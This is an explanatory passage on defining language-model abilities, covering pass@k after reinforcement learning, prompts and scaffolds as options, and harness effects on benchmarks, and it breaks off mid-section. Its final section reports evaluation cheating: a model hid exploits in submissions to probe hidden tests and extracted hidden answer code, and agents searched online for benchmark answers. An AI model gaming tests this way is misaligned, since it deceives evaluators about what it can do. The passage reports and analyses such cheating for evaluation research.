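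Length limits distort the comparison too. Base models tend to write longer responses, and a response cut off before its answer counts as wrong. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of room in 30.6% of its responses, and its trained version in 12.2%. Yang therefore ran a cleaner test on 1,060 competition problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The table gives the trained model's pass@k minus the base model's:

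| Trained model | Difference at k = 1 | Difference at k = 128 | Crossover supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +0.076 | −0.020 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +0.114 | −0.021 | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +0.053 | +0.008 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +0.037 | −0.001 | No |

The two smaller models lost some coverage, but the two larger ones showed no clear loss. In controlled runs that started from one small base model, all four versions trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the base at around k = 200 and stayed behind up to k = 4,096, measured on 3,000 new problems.

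Yang also found that training improved results on most hard problems. The losses came from 2–3% of the problems that the base model could solve, on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. Voting would make this worse, and even giving the model the first part of a correct solution usually didn't help.

In this study, results on two AIME problems show that whether training adds or removes an ability depends on the option set. The base model solved each problem in 14 of 128 responses, a rate of about 0.11. After training, ProRL solved the first in 105 of 128 responses and the second in none. If the option is a single response and the threshold is one half, training added the ability to solve the first problem and removed nothing, since the base model couldn't solve the second either. If the option is to draw 128 responses, the base model could solve both, so training added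 nothing and removed the ability to solve the second. Much of the dispute over whether training "adds abilities" arises because people count different things as an option.

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, represents a model as a fixed set of strategies, each with a probability of being used. Raising the probability of one strategy lowers that of others, so if each strategy is the only one that solves certain problems, every gain in pass@1 makes some problem less likely to be solved. The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't settle whether training creates new abilities, because Liu assumes that the base model already uses every strategy with some positive probability and that training can neither invent a strategy nor improve one. With these assumptions, the analysis could not show a new ability even if real training produced one.

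*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that training enabled the model to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. As training continued, the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems, which hid the gains in the overall score. The new successes are better evidence for new abilities than a rise in pass@1, but 256 failures don't show that p was zero. With p = 0.001, a model would fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time.

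Zhai and colleagues report gains from training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a search tool, on questions that need two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the base model solved 77 and the trained model 81. The trained model solved five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in five. On mathematics without the search tool, both models solved 84 of 100. Training the model to imitate expert examples of the same training questions lowered the score on the two-search questions to 73, though in Yang's controlled mathematics runs a model trained in a similar way stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts.

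In theory, Zhai and colleagues define a model's "capability boundary" as the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Sampling from the full distribution can already produce every string within the length limit, so no training could expand the boundary on this definition. But their evidence uses 64 attempts, so it only supports claims about what a model can solve within 64 attempts.

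It seems that this kind of training often makes a model able to do in one response what it previously did rarely, and sometimes removes rare successes. Whether it also produces successes that had practically no chance before probably depends on the case. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reaches a similar view, noting that the results vary with the base model, the task and the length of training.

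### Whether one success shows an ability

If a model gives the right answer on its fiftieth attempt, people will naturally say that it "was able to" answer. Boylan and Schultheis, in *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis*, explain why this can be true without showing much. "Luc was able to lift the suitcase last night" has two readings, which French separates. "Luc a pu soulever la valise" is *perfective*, meaning that it presents a completed event, and it implies that he lifted the suitcase. "Luc pouvait soulever la valise" is *imperfective*, and it can be true even if he left the suitcase alone because he was worried about his back.

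Boylan and Schultheis derive the difference from the conditional analysis. They observe that the perfective sentence presupposes that Luc tried. Since he did try, the closest world in which he tries is the actual one, so "if he tried, he would lift it" is true exactly when he lifted it. On the perfective reading, the conditional analysis even gives the natural verdict that the golfer Jones "wasn't able to" make the shot that time.

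If a language model answers correctly in one run, the perfective claim that it was able to answer is true of that run, as long as the model was trying in something like Harding and Sharadin's sense. The claim is false of the other forty-nine runs, in which the model answered wrongly. It is never true of the guesser, even when the guess is right, because the guesser picks its number without regard to the question. But someone deciding whether to use the model wants to know whether it *can* answer. Mandelkern and colleagues describe claims of that kind as hypothetical guarantees, or something close to them, that the subject will succeed if it tries. One correct response in fifty doesn't support such a guarantee, since the model's next response will probably be wrong. English uses "was able to" for both readings, so readers can easily take a report that a model "was able to" solve a problem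 to mean more than the evidence supports.

One success is still evidence, but its strength depends on the number of attempts. Suppose we know only that a system produced the right answer at least once, and not whether it is the bare-prompt model or the guesser. With one attempt, the model is 20 times as likely as the guesser to do this. The ratio falls to about 9 with 100 attempts and about 2 with 693. The answer's length also matters. A system that picks tokens at random would practically never write a correct proof of a thousand tokens, so a single proof of that length rules out that kind of luck even after thousands of attempts, though the model might have memorised it.

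## Prompts as options

A success rate depends on both the model and the prompt. In the three-digit case, asking for step-by-step work raises the success rate from 0.02 to 0.60 without changing the model's parameters. To decide what the model can do, we must therefore decide which prompts count as its options. Evaluators often try several prompts, keep the one that works best, and credit the model with that result.

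### Searching for the best prompt

This practice treats prompts as the options. Let s(P, q) be the probability that the model answers question q correctly when it receives q with prompt P. Then the model can answer questions of a certain kind if and only if

there is an admissible prompt P such that s(P, q) ≥ 1/2 for every question q of that kind.

In practice, evaluators settle for a high average over the questions. This makes no difference in the three-digit case, where every question has the same figures.

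Only one prompt has to work, so a bad result with one prompt doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. The definition is therefore consistent with the distinction between competence and performance. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reasons similarly about cases where large models do worse than small ones. Asking for brief answers reversed the gap, and the paper concludes that standard prompts had masked the large models' "latent capabilities" on 7.7% of benchmark problems.

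The definition makes it much easier to show that a model can do something than to show that it can't. One successful prompt shows that it can, but a failed search may only mean that the searcher missed the right prompt. Search methods do go wrong. In one test in *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026), a model scored 0.67 on a financial task without optimisation but averaged 0.31 with an automatic optimiser, because three of the optimiser's five runs collapsed.

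A negative claim is safer when there is an independent reason why no prompt could work. *Compile as Hypothesis* also limited a model's output to 150 tokens, which is too short for the answer however the prompt is worded. The model's score fell to 0.15, and none of six ways of optimising the prompt raised it above the floor.

### How much the wording matters

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, compared five ways of prompting six models on seven benchmarks, which covered general reasoning, mathematics and medicine. Their baseline was a standard prompt from HELM, the testing framework set out in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). It contains no worked examples and doesn't ask for reasoning. Another method kept HELM's instruction but changed the format, and a third added a request for step-by-step reasoning. The last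 two searched automatically for helpful worked examples, and one of these also searched for better instructions. The searches used separate training questions and never touched the test questions. The table gives each model's average accuracy over the seven benchmarks:

| Model | HELM baseline | Step-by-step | Best of the five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
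| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 59.0% | 60.4% |

The best method added about 6 percentage points on average, and the ranking of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o was behind Gemini 2.0 Flash with the baseline prompt (81.1% to 84.0%) but ahead when each had its best prompt (90.7% to 84.2%). Some of the other reversals are within the margin of error. On a set of medical calculations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet overtook o3 Mini by 35.3% to 34.7%, but each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points. Claude had been 13 points behind with the baseline prompt, so the prompt changed the comparison even though it's unclear which model is now ahead.

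These gains are slightly overstated. The baseline was one of the five methods, so a model's best score could never be lower than its baseline score, and picking the highest of several noisy scores favours lucky ones. Optimising a prompt can also make a model perform worse. On MMLU-Pro, a set of reasoning questions, the method that searched for both examples and instructions lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 64.7% to 56.5%.

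Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) found larger changes in ranking in *Optimization before Evaluation*. They used GPT-4o as a critic to improve the instructions separately for each of five anonymised models from 2024, on eight datasets. The rankings before and after optimisation had an average Kendall's tau of 0.23 (1 means that two rankings agree completely, and −1 that one reverses the other), so only about six in ten pairs of models kept their order. They didn't repeat the optimisation, so chance may account for some of the changes in ranking.

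Part of the apparent effect of wording comes from the way testers mark answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with twelve prompt templates and found that rigid marking often rejected correct answers in an unexpected form. When a language model judged the answers instead, the differences between prompts shrank substantially. Rigid marking may also explain some of the largest differences reported earlier, such as the gap of up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning that *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites. If a model wrote the right answer in a form that the marker didn't accept, it could already answer the question, and a better prompt only changed the form of its answer to one that the marker accepted.

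Better marking doesn't remove the effect entirely. *AlienBench* (2026), which uses judges to score the structural novelty of models' outputs, compared its standard prompt with five rewordings. The average score of one recent model, Mistral Large 4, ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 depending on the wording. Correlations between the model rankings under any two wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97.

It is less clear whether a better prompt can make up for a weaker model. According to *Knowing How to Edit* (2025), optimisation can't overcome a model's inherent limits, and the gap between LLaMA-8B and GPT-4o was much larger than the gain from any prompting method. But in Aali and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 4B slightly overtook Llama 3.3 70B, a model about eighteen times its size, on three benchmarks when each model had its best prompt. If a model's ability is defined as what it does with its best prompt,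 then by definition no prompt can take it past its limits. The claim is informative only if something else, such as the model's size, fixes those limits.

### Prompts that contain the answer

So far, nothing restricts what a prompt may contain. In the three-digit case, a prompt that says "The answer is 417" would give a success rate near 1 on a question whose answer is 417. It would fail on most other questions, and the definition above excludes it for that reason, because it requires one prompt that works for all of them. But suppose we reverse the order and say that the model can answer when

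for every question q of that kind, there is a prompt P such that s(P, q) ≥ 1/2.

With this option set, each question can have its own prompt, and each prompt can contain the answer. A program that copies the last three-digit number in its input would then count as able to answer every question. The guesser would still fail, since it ignores its input. But this option set is hardly better than one that makes every system able to do everything, because it gives the ability to anything that can copy.

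Real models are easy to steer with prompts chosen for each target. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, studied this with control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering a system through its inputs. They call a token y *reachable* from a text x₀ with k tokens if placing some string of at most k tokens before x₀ makes y the model's next token under greedy decoding. They used search algorithms to look for such strings for 5,000 Wikipedia snippets, each 8 to 32 tokens long. With at most ten tokens, they could steer each of the three models they tested to the snippet's true next token more than 97% of the time.

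They also tried other targets, picked from the 75 tokens that the model rated most likely, and the searches succeeded at least 85% of the time. When they picked targets evenly from the whole range of likelihood, the searches succeeded 46.43% of the time for one model, Falcon-7b. Four tokens or fewer were sometimes enough to turn one of the least likely tokens into the most likely one.

All these figures are lower bounds, because a search can miss a string that would have worked. Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on what a prompt can do to the output of a single *self-attention layer*, a part of the network in which information passes between tokens. If the text x₀ pushes the layer's output too far from a target, no prompt of k tokens can correct it, although the limit loosens as k grows. Because the theorem covers only one layer, it doesn't establish what a whole model can't be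 made to write.

The experiments tested small models from 2023 on a single output token, so they don't show that a short prompt could steer a current model through a whole proof. More importantly for an account of ability, the search algorithm was given the target and looked for a separate prompt each time. A prompt found this way, like the request "write 417", doesn't test whether the model could have worked out the answer.

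Requiring one prompt for all questions removes this problem but leaves another. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved a theorem about transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. There is a single transformer Γ of finite size such that, for every computable function φ, some finite prompt π makes Γ compute φ(x) for every input x. The prompt doesn't depend on x, so it can't be a list of answers, since there may be infinitely many inputs.

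The proof works by making Γ run programs:

1. Write φ as a program for a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. Its instructions move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction or halt.
2. Encode this program as the prompt, using a vocabulary of only 23 tokens.
3. Let Γ carry out one instruction at a time and record each one in its output. From this record it can work out what is on the tapes at any point.
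4. When the program halts, Γ writes out the result.

Qiu and colleagues chose the parameters of Γ by hand to make this work. They also assumed exact arithmetic, a simplified form of attention and a response that may be as long as the computation requires. Their result doesn't show whether a trained model has such prompts, since training might never produce parameters that run programs so accurately, and real models have length limits.

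The theorem implies that if any prompt counts as an option, Γ can do whatever any computer can do, even though everything specific to the task comes from whoever wrote the prompt. Much the same is true of a computer with no software. It would play chess if given the right program, but nobody would say that it can play chess in the way that a chess program can.

### Restricting the prompts

An evaluator can restrict the admissible prompts in several ways. The table shows the effect of each restriction on its own in the three-digit case, assuming that the step-by-step prompt is the best prompt that gives no information about particular answers.

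| Restriction | Best success rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | Near 1 | A program that copies numbers also passes |
| The prompt may not state the answer | Near 1 | "One less than 418" is still allowed |
| At most ten extra tokens | Near 1 | The answer is only one token long |
| One prompt for all questions | 0.60 | Near 1 if a list of answers fits in the prompt |
| The writer doesn't know the answers | 0.60 | The writer may still supply the method |
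| Typical of deployment | 0.02 or 0.60 | The verdict depends on users' habits |

A ban on prompts that state the answer is hard to make precise. If it covers only the answer, a prompt can still hint at the answer. If it covers everything that makes the right answer easier to find, it also rules out definitions and worked examples, which people often give each other without casting doubt on anyone's ability.

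Limiting a prompt's length works badly because short strings can contain a lot of information. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so a single token is more than enough to pick out one of a thousand answers. A limit strict enough to exclude prompts that encode the answer would therefore exclude almost every useful instruction. A length limit would work better for longer answers, such as proofs.

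Using one prompt for all questions prevents the prompt from being tailored to each answer, as long as there are too many questions to list. But different questions may need different approaches. *Less Is More* (2026) tried more than 45 prompts on a set of hard true-or-false questions in formal mathematics. The best results of one model, gpt-oss-120b, levelled off at about 71–79%. The paper suggests using two specialised prompts and an outside program that chooses between them by the form of the question. This could be legitimate, but the rule for choosing must not use the answers, because then the prompts "say true" and "say false" would be enough for a perfect score.

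Requiring the writer not to know the answers applies the information test to the writer. It rules out "write 417" as well as steering prompts that an algorithm finds by searching for a known target. Taken literally, though, it makes a string's admissibility depend on who wrote it. It's simpler to fix the prompt before choosing the test questions. Aali and colleagues came close to this by keeping their searches away from the test set. If a prompt fixed beforehand still works, it can't be because someone put the answers in it.

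The remaining case is a prompt that supplies a complete method, as the prompts for Γ do. One could test such a prompt on a much weaker model. If that model does just as well, the prompt probably contains most of what the task requires. But a stronger model may need skill even to follow good instructions, and there is no sharp line between advice and a full set of instructions. The most defensible option set therefore seems to contain prompts that are fixed in advance and work across many new questions, with a note of how much of the method they supply. On this option set, the model in the three-digit case can answer, at 0.60.

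### Whether a prompt is anyone's option

A more basic objection to treating prompts as options is that a user or developer usually writes them. They therefore fail the performance test, as do the other background conditions that a tester chooses. For the model, a prompt is more like a circumstance, as the wording of an exam question is for a student.

If prompts are circumstances rather than options, more of them may have to lead to success. An agent needs only one successful option to have an ability, but success in one favourable circumstance usually isn't enough. If someone hid a magnet behind the dartboard and gave Susie a steel dart, she might hit the bullseye every time, but that doesn't mean she can hit it now. For circumstances, Jaster's requirement that an agent succeed in a sufficiently high proportion of relevant situations seems more suitable.

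In the three-digit case, suppose that a share u of users ask for step-by-step work and the rest send only the question. The model's overall success rate is then

0.60u + 0.02(1 − u)

which reaches one half when u is about 0.83. If prompts are options, the model can answer even if nobody ever asks for step-by-step work. If they are circumstances weighted by how often they occur, it can answer only when about five users in six ask for it. Teaching users to write better prompts would then give the model a new ability without changing the model. That sounds odd as a claim about the model, but it's a sensible thing to say about how well the model serves its users.

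HELM, designed in 2022, is an early example of this choice. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* divides each test into a scenario (what the tester wants), a model with an adaptation process (how to get it) and metrics (how good the results are). Prompting is a form of adaptation, so HELM separates it from the task. In practice, though, HELM's leaderboards have usually given every model the same fixed prompt. Sadjoli and colleagues call this kind of evaluation *model-centric*, because it treats the model as an interface that should work with whatever prompt it receives. On this view, the prompt's wording is part of how users behave.

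Their own *application-centric* proposal is that a company building a product on a model should compare models after tuning the prompt, because it will tune the prompt anyway. The two approaches suit different decisions. A company whose customers write their own prompts needs to know how well a model performs on ordinary prompts, while one that controls the prompt needs to know how well the model performs with the best prompt the company can find.

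"The model can do X" is also a different claim from "a user can do X with the model". In Harding and Sharadin's example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model, even if the model itself can't. Prompts are options for the user in the ordinary sense, because the user writes them and can choose between them. One successful prompt is therefore enough to show that the user has the ability, just as one successful throw is enough for Smith.

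This reading needs no special ban on prompts that contain the answer. A user who doesn't know that the answer is 417 can't choose "write 417" as a way to find it out, any more than Lizzie can choose button seven as a way to win. The information test also explains why users of the same model can differ in their abilities. A user who has never heard of step-by-step prompting will send the bare question and almost always get a wrong answer, while a colleague who knows about it will usually get a right one. Only the colleague is able to get the answer on the subjective reading, but both are on the objective reading, since both could type the better prompt.

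For dangerous abilities, the objective reading may be safer. A developer deciding whether to release a model can't assume users will never discover a prompt that works, because one user can find it and tell the others.

### Prompts that the model writes

The objection that prompts are someone else's act is weaker when the model writes the text it then uses. The simplest example is step-by-step working, where the model continues from the steps it has already written and so in effect extends its own prompt.

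The study by Aali and colleagues gives a fairly clean measure of how much this helps, because two of its methods used the same structure but only one asked the model to write out its reasoning. Asking for reasoning raised average accuracy across models and benchmarks from 61.4% to 66.2%. Some individual gains were much larger. Qwen3 4B went from 41.7% to 66.2% on MMLU-Pro, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 20.6% to 35.3% on the medical calculations. The request contained no information about any particular question, so the improvement must come from what the models wrote in response.

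The tester still had to ask the model to work through the problem. But o3 Mini, the only one of the six classed as a reasoning model, did no better on average with the request (72.7%) than without it (73.2%), probably because it works through problems without being told to. For such a model, a step that used to depend on the user has become part of how the model responds.

In the three-digit case, suppose the model receives only the question and works step by step with probability r. The formula for users applies with r in place of u, so the success rate again reaches one half when r is about 0.83. But r describes the model's own behaviour. The working is part of the model's response, so it passes the performance test, and we can credit the model with the result without asking what its users know.

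Models can also write instructions or examples for later use, but the evidence that this helps is weaker. One search by Aali and colleagues had the model attempt training questions, kept attempts that scored well, and put up to three of them into the prompt as examples. The model therefore wrote its own worked examples, but the answers to the training questions determined which ones were kept. On average, this search and the more elaborate one reached 66.3% accuracy, compared with 66.2% for a simple request for reasoning.

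*Compile as Hypothesis* tested GEPA, a method in which a language model reflects on earlier attempts and rewrites the prompt. On a set of very hard exam questions, GEPA produced plausible rules about chemical notation and about when certain approximations in physics apply. These rules did not improve results on held-out questions. All six methods compared got only 2 or 3 of 30 questions right. A sample this small could easily hide a modest gain, but a further round with 100 questions also ended in a tie. The paper recommends changing the model rather than the prompt when the problem is missing knowledge.

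GEPA did better on a test of whether a model follows detailed instructions. Aali and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B scored 75.3% on this test with a prompt asking it to reason and 78.4% with a prompt from GEPA. This is a small gain for one model, but it fits the idea that new instructions help more when a model needs to organise what it can already do than when it lacks a fact.

Even a prompt written entirely by the model may not be the model's own option. In these searches, a program outside the model decides when to write a new prompt, scores the candidates against known answers and keeps the best one, so the program makes the choice. By contrast, if the model in the three-digit case receives only the question and begins its output with an instruction to work step by step, it has done what a skilled user would have done for it.

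## Scaffolds, tools and actions in an environment as options

The programs that score and select prompts are one kind of scaffold. Others let a model click on a web page, run a program or make a move in a game, which a string of text can't do by itself. A scaffold affects ability in a way that a prompt doesn't, because it determines which of the model's strings count as actions.

### From text to action

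Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Mobile Agent*, describe how this works for a model that operates a phone. Each step has four parts:

1. A context function ψ turns the history h of the interaction into a prompt, for example by summarising it or cutting off the oldest part.
2. The model writes a string y, which may contain reasoning as well as a command.
3. A parser ξ extracts the command, a = ξ(y).
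4. The phone carries out the command and returns an observation, such as a new screenshot.

If the model writes two sentences about where the settings menu probably is and then a command to tap a certain point, only the tap reaches the phone. Many strings contain the same command, so the probability of an action is a sum:

Pr(a | h) = Σ Pr(y | ψ(h)), summed over every string y with ξ(y) = a

This has the same form as Harding and Sharadin's measure of availability, except that here a program determines which strings count as carrying out the action. It does so only for the simplest actions, and no parser determines, for example, which sequences of taps count as booking a flight.

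A sensible command may do nothing if it is in the wrong format. A model can also choose the right action and fail because the software carries out a different one. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Speedrun*, compared the keyboard and mouse inputs that agents sent with those that an application received, and found several errors in widely used tools.

Researchers who train such agents write the set of possible actions, or action space, as a union. In the survey by Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, it is

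A_agent = A_text ∪ A_action

A_text contains text for a person or a program to read. A_action contains commands that call a tool or change the environment, and special markers in the output usually show where each command begins and ends. A member of A_action may be a sequence of simpler actions, so the definition doesn't fix how large one action is.

The environment also limits the action space. According to *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), it defines which actions are permissible and what the model observes after each one. A short program therefore becomes an action when a scaffold sends it to an interpreter, and is only text if nothing will run it. To work out a model's actions, we need to know both which strings it can write and what the software does with them.

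### Counting what an agent did

Even with a fixed scaffold, there are several ways to count an agent's actions. Aggarwal and colleagues tested agents that operate a desktop computer and counted three things:

- A *response* is one completed output from the model.
- A *batch* is one request to the computer, which may contain several actions.
- An *action* is a single input, such as a click, a typed string or a wait.

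Clicking a field, typing a name and pressing Enter count as three actions, which make one batch if the agent sends them in one request and three if it sends them separately. The table gives averages per task for four agents on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. The averages include tasks the agents failed.

| Agent and reasoning setting | Tokens | Responses | Batches | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
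| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 1,564 | 18.5 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 1,795 | 16.1 | 14.0 | 23.8 |
| Kimi K3, high, single-call harness | 7,567 | 10.7 | 8.9 | 113.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.1, xhigh | 10,701 | 26.0 | 69.8 | 145.6 |

Kimi K3 took the fewest steps of the four systems when a step is counted as a response or batch, but nearly five times as many as Claude Opus 5 when each individual action is counted. If options are whatever an agent chooses between at each step, Kimi K3 made about nine choices per task on the first count and over a hundred on the second.

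Regrouping actions doesn't always affect success. When Aggarwal and colleagues restricted GPT-6 Astra to one action per response, its score stayed at 91.6%, but the average task took 183 seconds instead of 127. Dividing batches into single actions was an idle split for that model and those tasks.

The environment can change the counts too. A faster connection to the desktop raised Astra's average at low effort from 5.9 batches to 8.2 but barely changed its score. The average rose because screenshots sometimes arrived before the application had responded. After opening a "Save As" window, for example, the model received an image without the window and had to request another.

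### Three ways to treat a scaffold

We can treat a scaffold as something someone chooses, as part of the system that has the ability, or as a circumstance in which the model acts. In the three-digit case, the success rate with the code tool is 0.98, and what we can conclude from this depends on which reading we adopt.

If the scaffold is chosen, it is an option alongside the bare prompt and the step-by-step prompt. Choosing it then gives the answer with probability 0.98, but the ability belongs to the developer who connects the tool, just as it belongs to the user when the option is a prompt.

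If the scaffold is part of the system, the subject is the model together with the interpreter. That system can answer, again with a success rate of 0.98, and the performance test is not a problem because the system runs the program itself. This figure doesn't measure what the model would do without the interpreter. The other rows of the original table do, and the best success rate there is 0.60.

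If the scaffold is a circumstance, we need to know how often it occurs. Suppose that the tool is connected in a share v of the relevant situations and the model otherwise receives only the bare question. The overall success rate is then

0.98v + 0.02(1 − v)

which reaches one half when v is 0.5. If the model receives the step-by-step prompt whenever the tool is missing, the rate is at least 0.60 whatever v is, and the tool no longer affects the verdict.

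These readings also help to decide whether a code tool is more like a tennis player's racquet or a second player who hits the ball for her. Suppose a different scaffold ignored the model, solved each question with its own program and returned the number. It could also score 0.98, but it would score the same with the guesser. With the ordinary code tool, the guesser would write no useful program and still be right once in a thousand tries. Trying a much weaker model therefore helps to show where the skill lies, as it does for prompts. By this test, an interpreter is more like the racquet.

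A scaffold, like a prompt, can also contain answers. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) had to exclude one scaffold for a test of airline customer service because it gave the model worked examples and data from the benchmark had leaked into the scaffold.

The developer connects the code interpreter, but once it is connected, the model can write a program and have it run. So one scaffold can be an option for the developer and also give the model further options.

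### Whether a fixed scaffold belongs to the model

Harding and Sharadin propose treating a feature of the scaffolding as part of the model to the extent that it stays fixed across all evaluations of that model, and treating features that vary as background conditions. They regard the choice as largely a convention, which evaluators should judge by how useful it is. Under this rule, they exclude the decoding procedure from the model because testers often change it.

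The rule works less well when a scaffold starts to vary. Suppose that every tester of a model uses a scaffold that deletes the model's reasoning after each move in a game. By the rule, this deletion is part of the model. If one tester then starts keeping the reasoning, the deletion becomes a background condition for everyone who uses the model, even though nobody has changed its parameters.

Moving a feature out of the model can also change a verdict, but only from "unable" to "able". Harding and Sharadin's definition needs only one set of background conditions that works. While the feature is fixed, testers search only the conditions that include it. Letting it vary adds conditions to the search without removing any. In the three-digit case, if every tester sent only the bare question under ordinary sampling, the model would count as unable, with a success rate of 0.02, until a tester connected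 the code tool.

Harding and Sharadin also suggest that an especially complex scaffold, such as one that chains many model calls together, creates a new model. This fits how people ordinarily name a product separately from the model inside it. But complexity comes in degrees, and a complex scaffold may vary from test to test. Under the main rule, it would then be a background condition, while under this suggestion each version would be a different model. Since the boundary is conventional, it is safest to name the scaffold in the ability claim.

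### One model with two harnesses

A recent result shows how much this can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with a human baseline, so it isn't simply the share of games solved. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the same model in two harnesses on the same day:

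| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter also keeps its hidden reasoning available between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction) so that it can still use earlier work. The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best in each column, but they come from different effort settings. The gap is 35.9 points when both harnesses use maximum effort and 45.1 points when both use high effort.

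OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Retaining the reasoning and using compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra make the explanation more credible.

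Astra's 62.7% can be compared with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness, because ARC Prize gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. The 99.9% is evidence that Astra can play these games almost perfectly, by this measure, when it has the memory features its developer designed for it. If one working scaffold is enough to show ability, the 99.9% is the better evidence of what Astra can do. It doesn't show that Astra would do as well in a customer's own scaffold.

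The 62.7% score reflects both the model and its scaffold, because the Standard harness is also a scaffold. Human players normally remember their reasoning from one move to the next, but the Standard harness does not carry the model's reasoning over, so the Provider Adapter is closer to the human test in this respect. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness that let it execute its own code, and Astra wrote maze solvers and other tools for particular games. Because the human players had no such tools, ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

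These distinctions soon disappeared from public discussion. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score in a sentence that names the model but no harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people then compared this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the other harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did too.

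### Many models with many scaffolds

Testing one model with two scaffolds can't show whether one scaffold is better in general or just suits that model. To find out, researchers have to test each of several models with each of several scaffolds. Kapoor and colleagues built infrastructure for such comparisons and ran 21,730 trials with nine models on nine benchmarks. Earlier work had tested four or more of those models with the same scaffold on only two of the benchmarks.

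Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed a later version of these data, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They counted each reasoning setting as a separate model, which is another decision about where the model ends. They then estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

R = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/t + V_MS/s + V_E/(ts))

V_M is the variation between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. V_MT reflects how well particular models suit particular tasks, V_MS reflects how well they suit particular scaffolds, and V_E is the remaining noise. The benchmark has t tasks and s scaffolds.

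Adding tasks shrinks every term that contains t but does not change V_MS/s. If V_MS is as large as V_M, R cannot exceed 0.67 with two scaffolds or 0.91 with ten, however many tasks there are. In the real data, Hardy and colleagues estimated that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise R by at most 0.097.

Rankings of complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, had a reliability between 0.935 and 0.994, depending on the benchmark. For rankings of the underlying models, reliability was between 0.148 and 0.841. The difference comes partly from how the rankings treated compatibility between model and scaffold. If a model works unusually well with one scaffold, this is a real advantage of the combined system, but it is a source of error in a ranking of models that is supposed to hold across scaffolds. Whether compatibility counts towards ability or as noise therefore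 depends on whether the scaffold is part of the subject being assessed or a circumstance.

The estimates for models are rough, because each benchmark in the original set has only two or three scaffolds. But the computer-use tests contain a clear example of compatibility. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna both directly and through Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. Even with this one model, neither setup was better at every level of reasoning effort. Codex raised the score from 61.8% to 75.6% at low effort but lowered it from 75.6% to 67.6% at medium effort. At high effort, the two were 2 points apart.

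### Runs in which the model cheats

An environment can also make actions available that its designers didn't intend. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task. Evaluators must decide whether such a run is a success, a failure or no evidence at all.

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, faced this decision when measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one run, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other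 public model it had tested in the same harness.

An invented example shows how the scoring works. In 100 runs, a model cheats 40 times and honestly solves 36 of the other 60 tasks. The table gives its success rate under each rule beside METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol:

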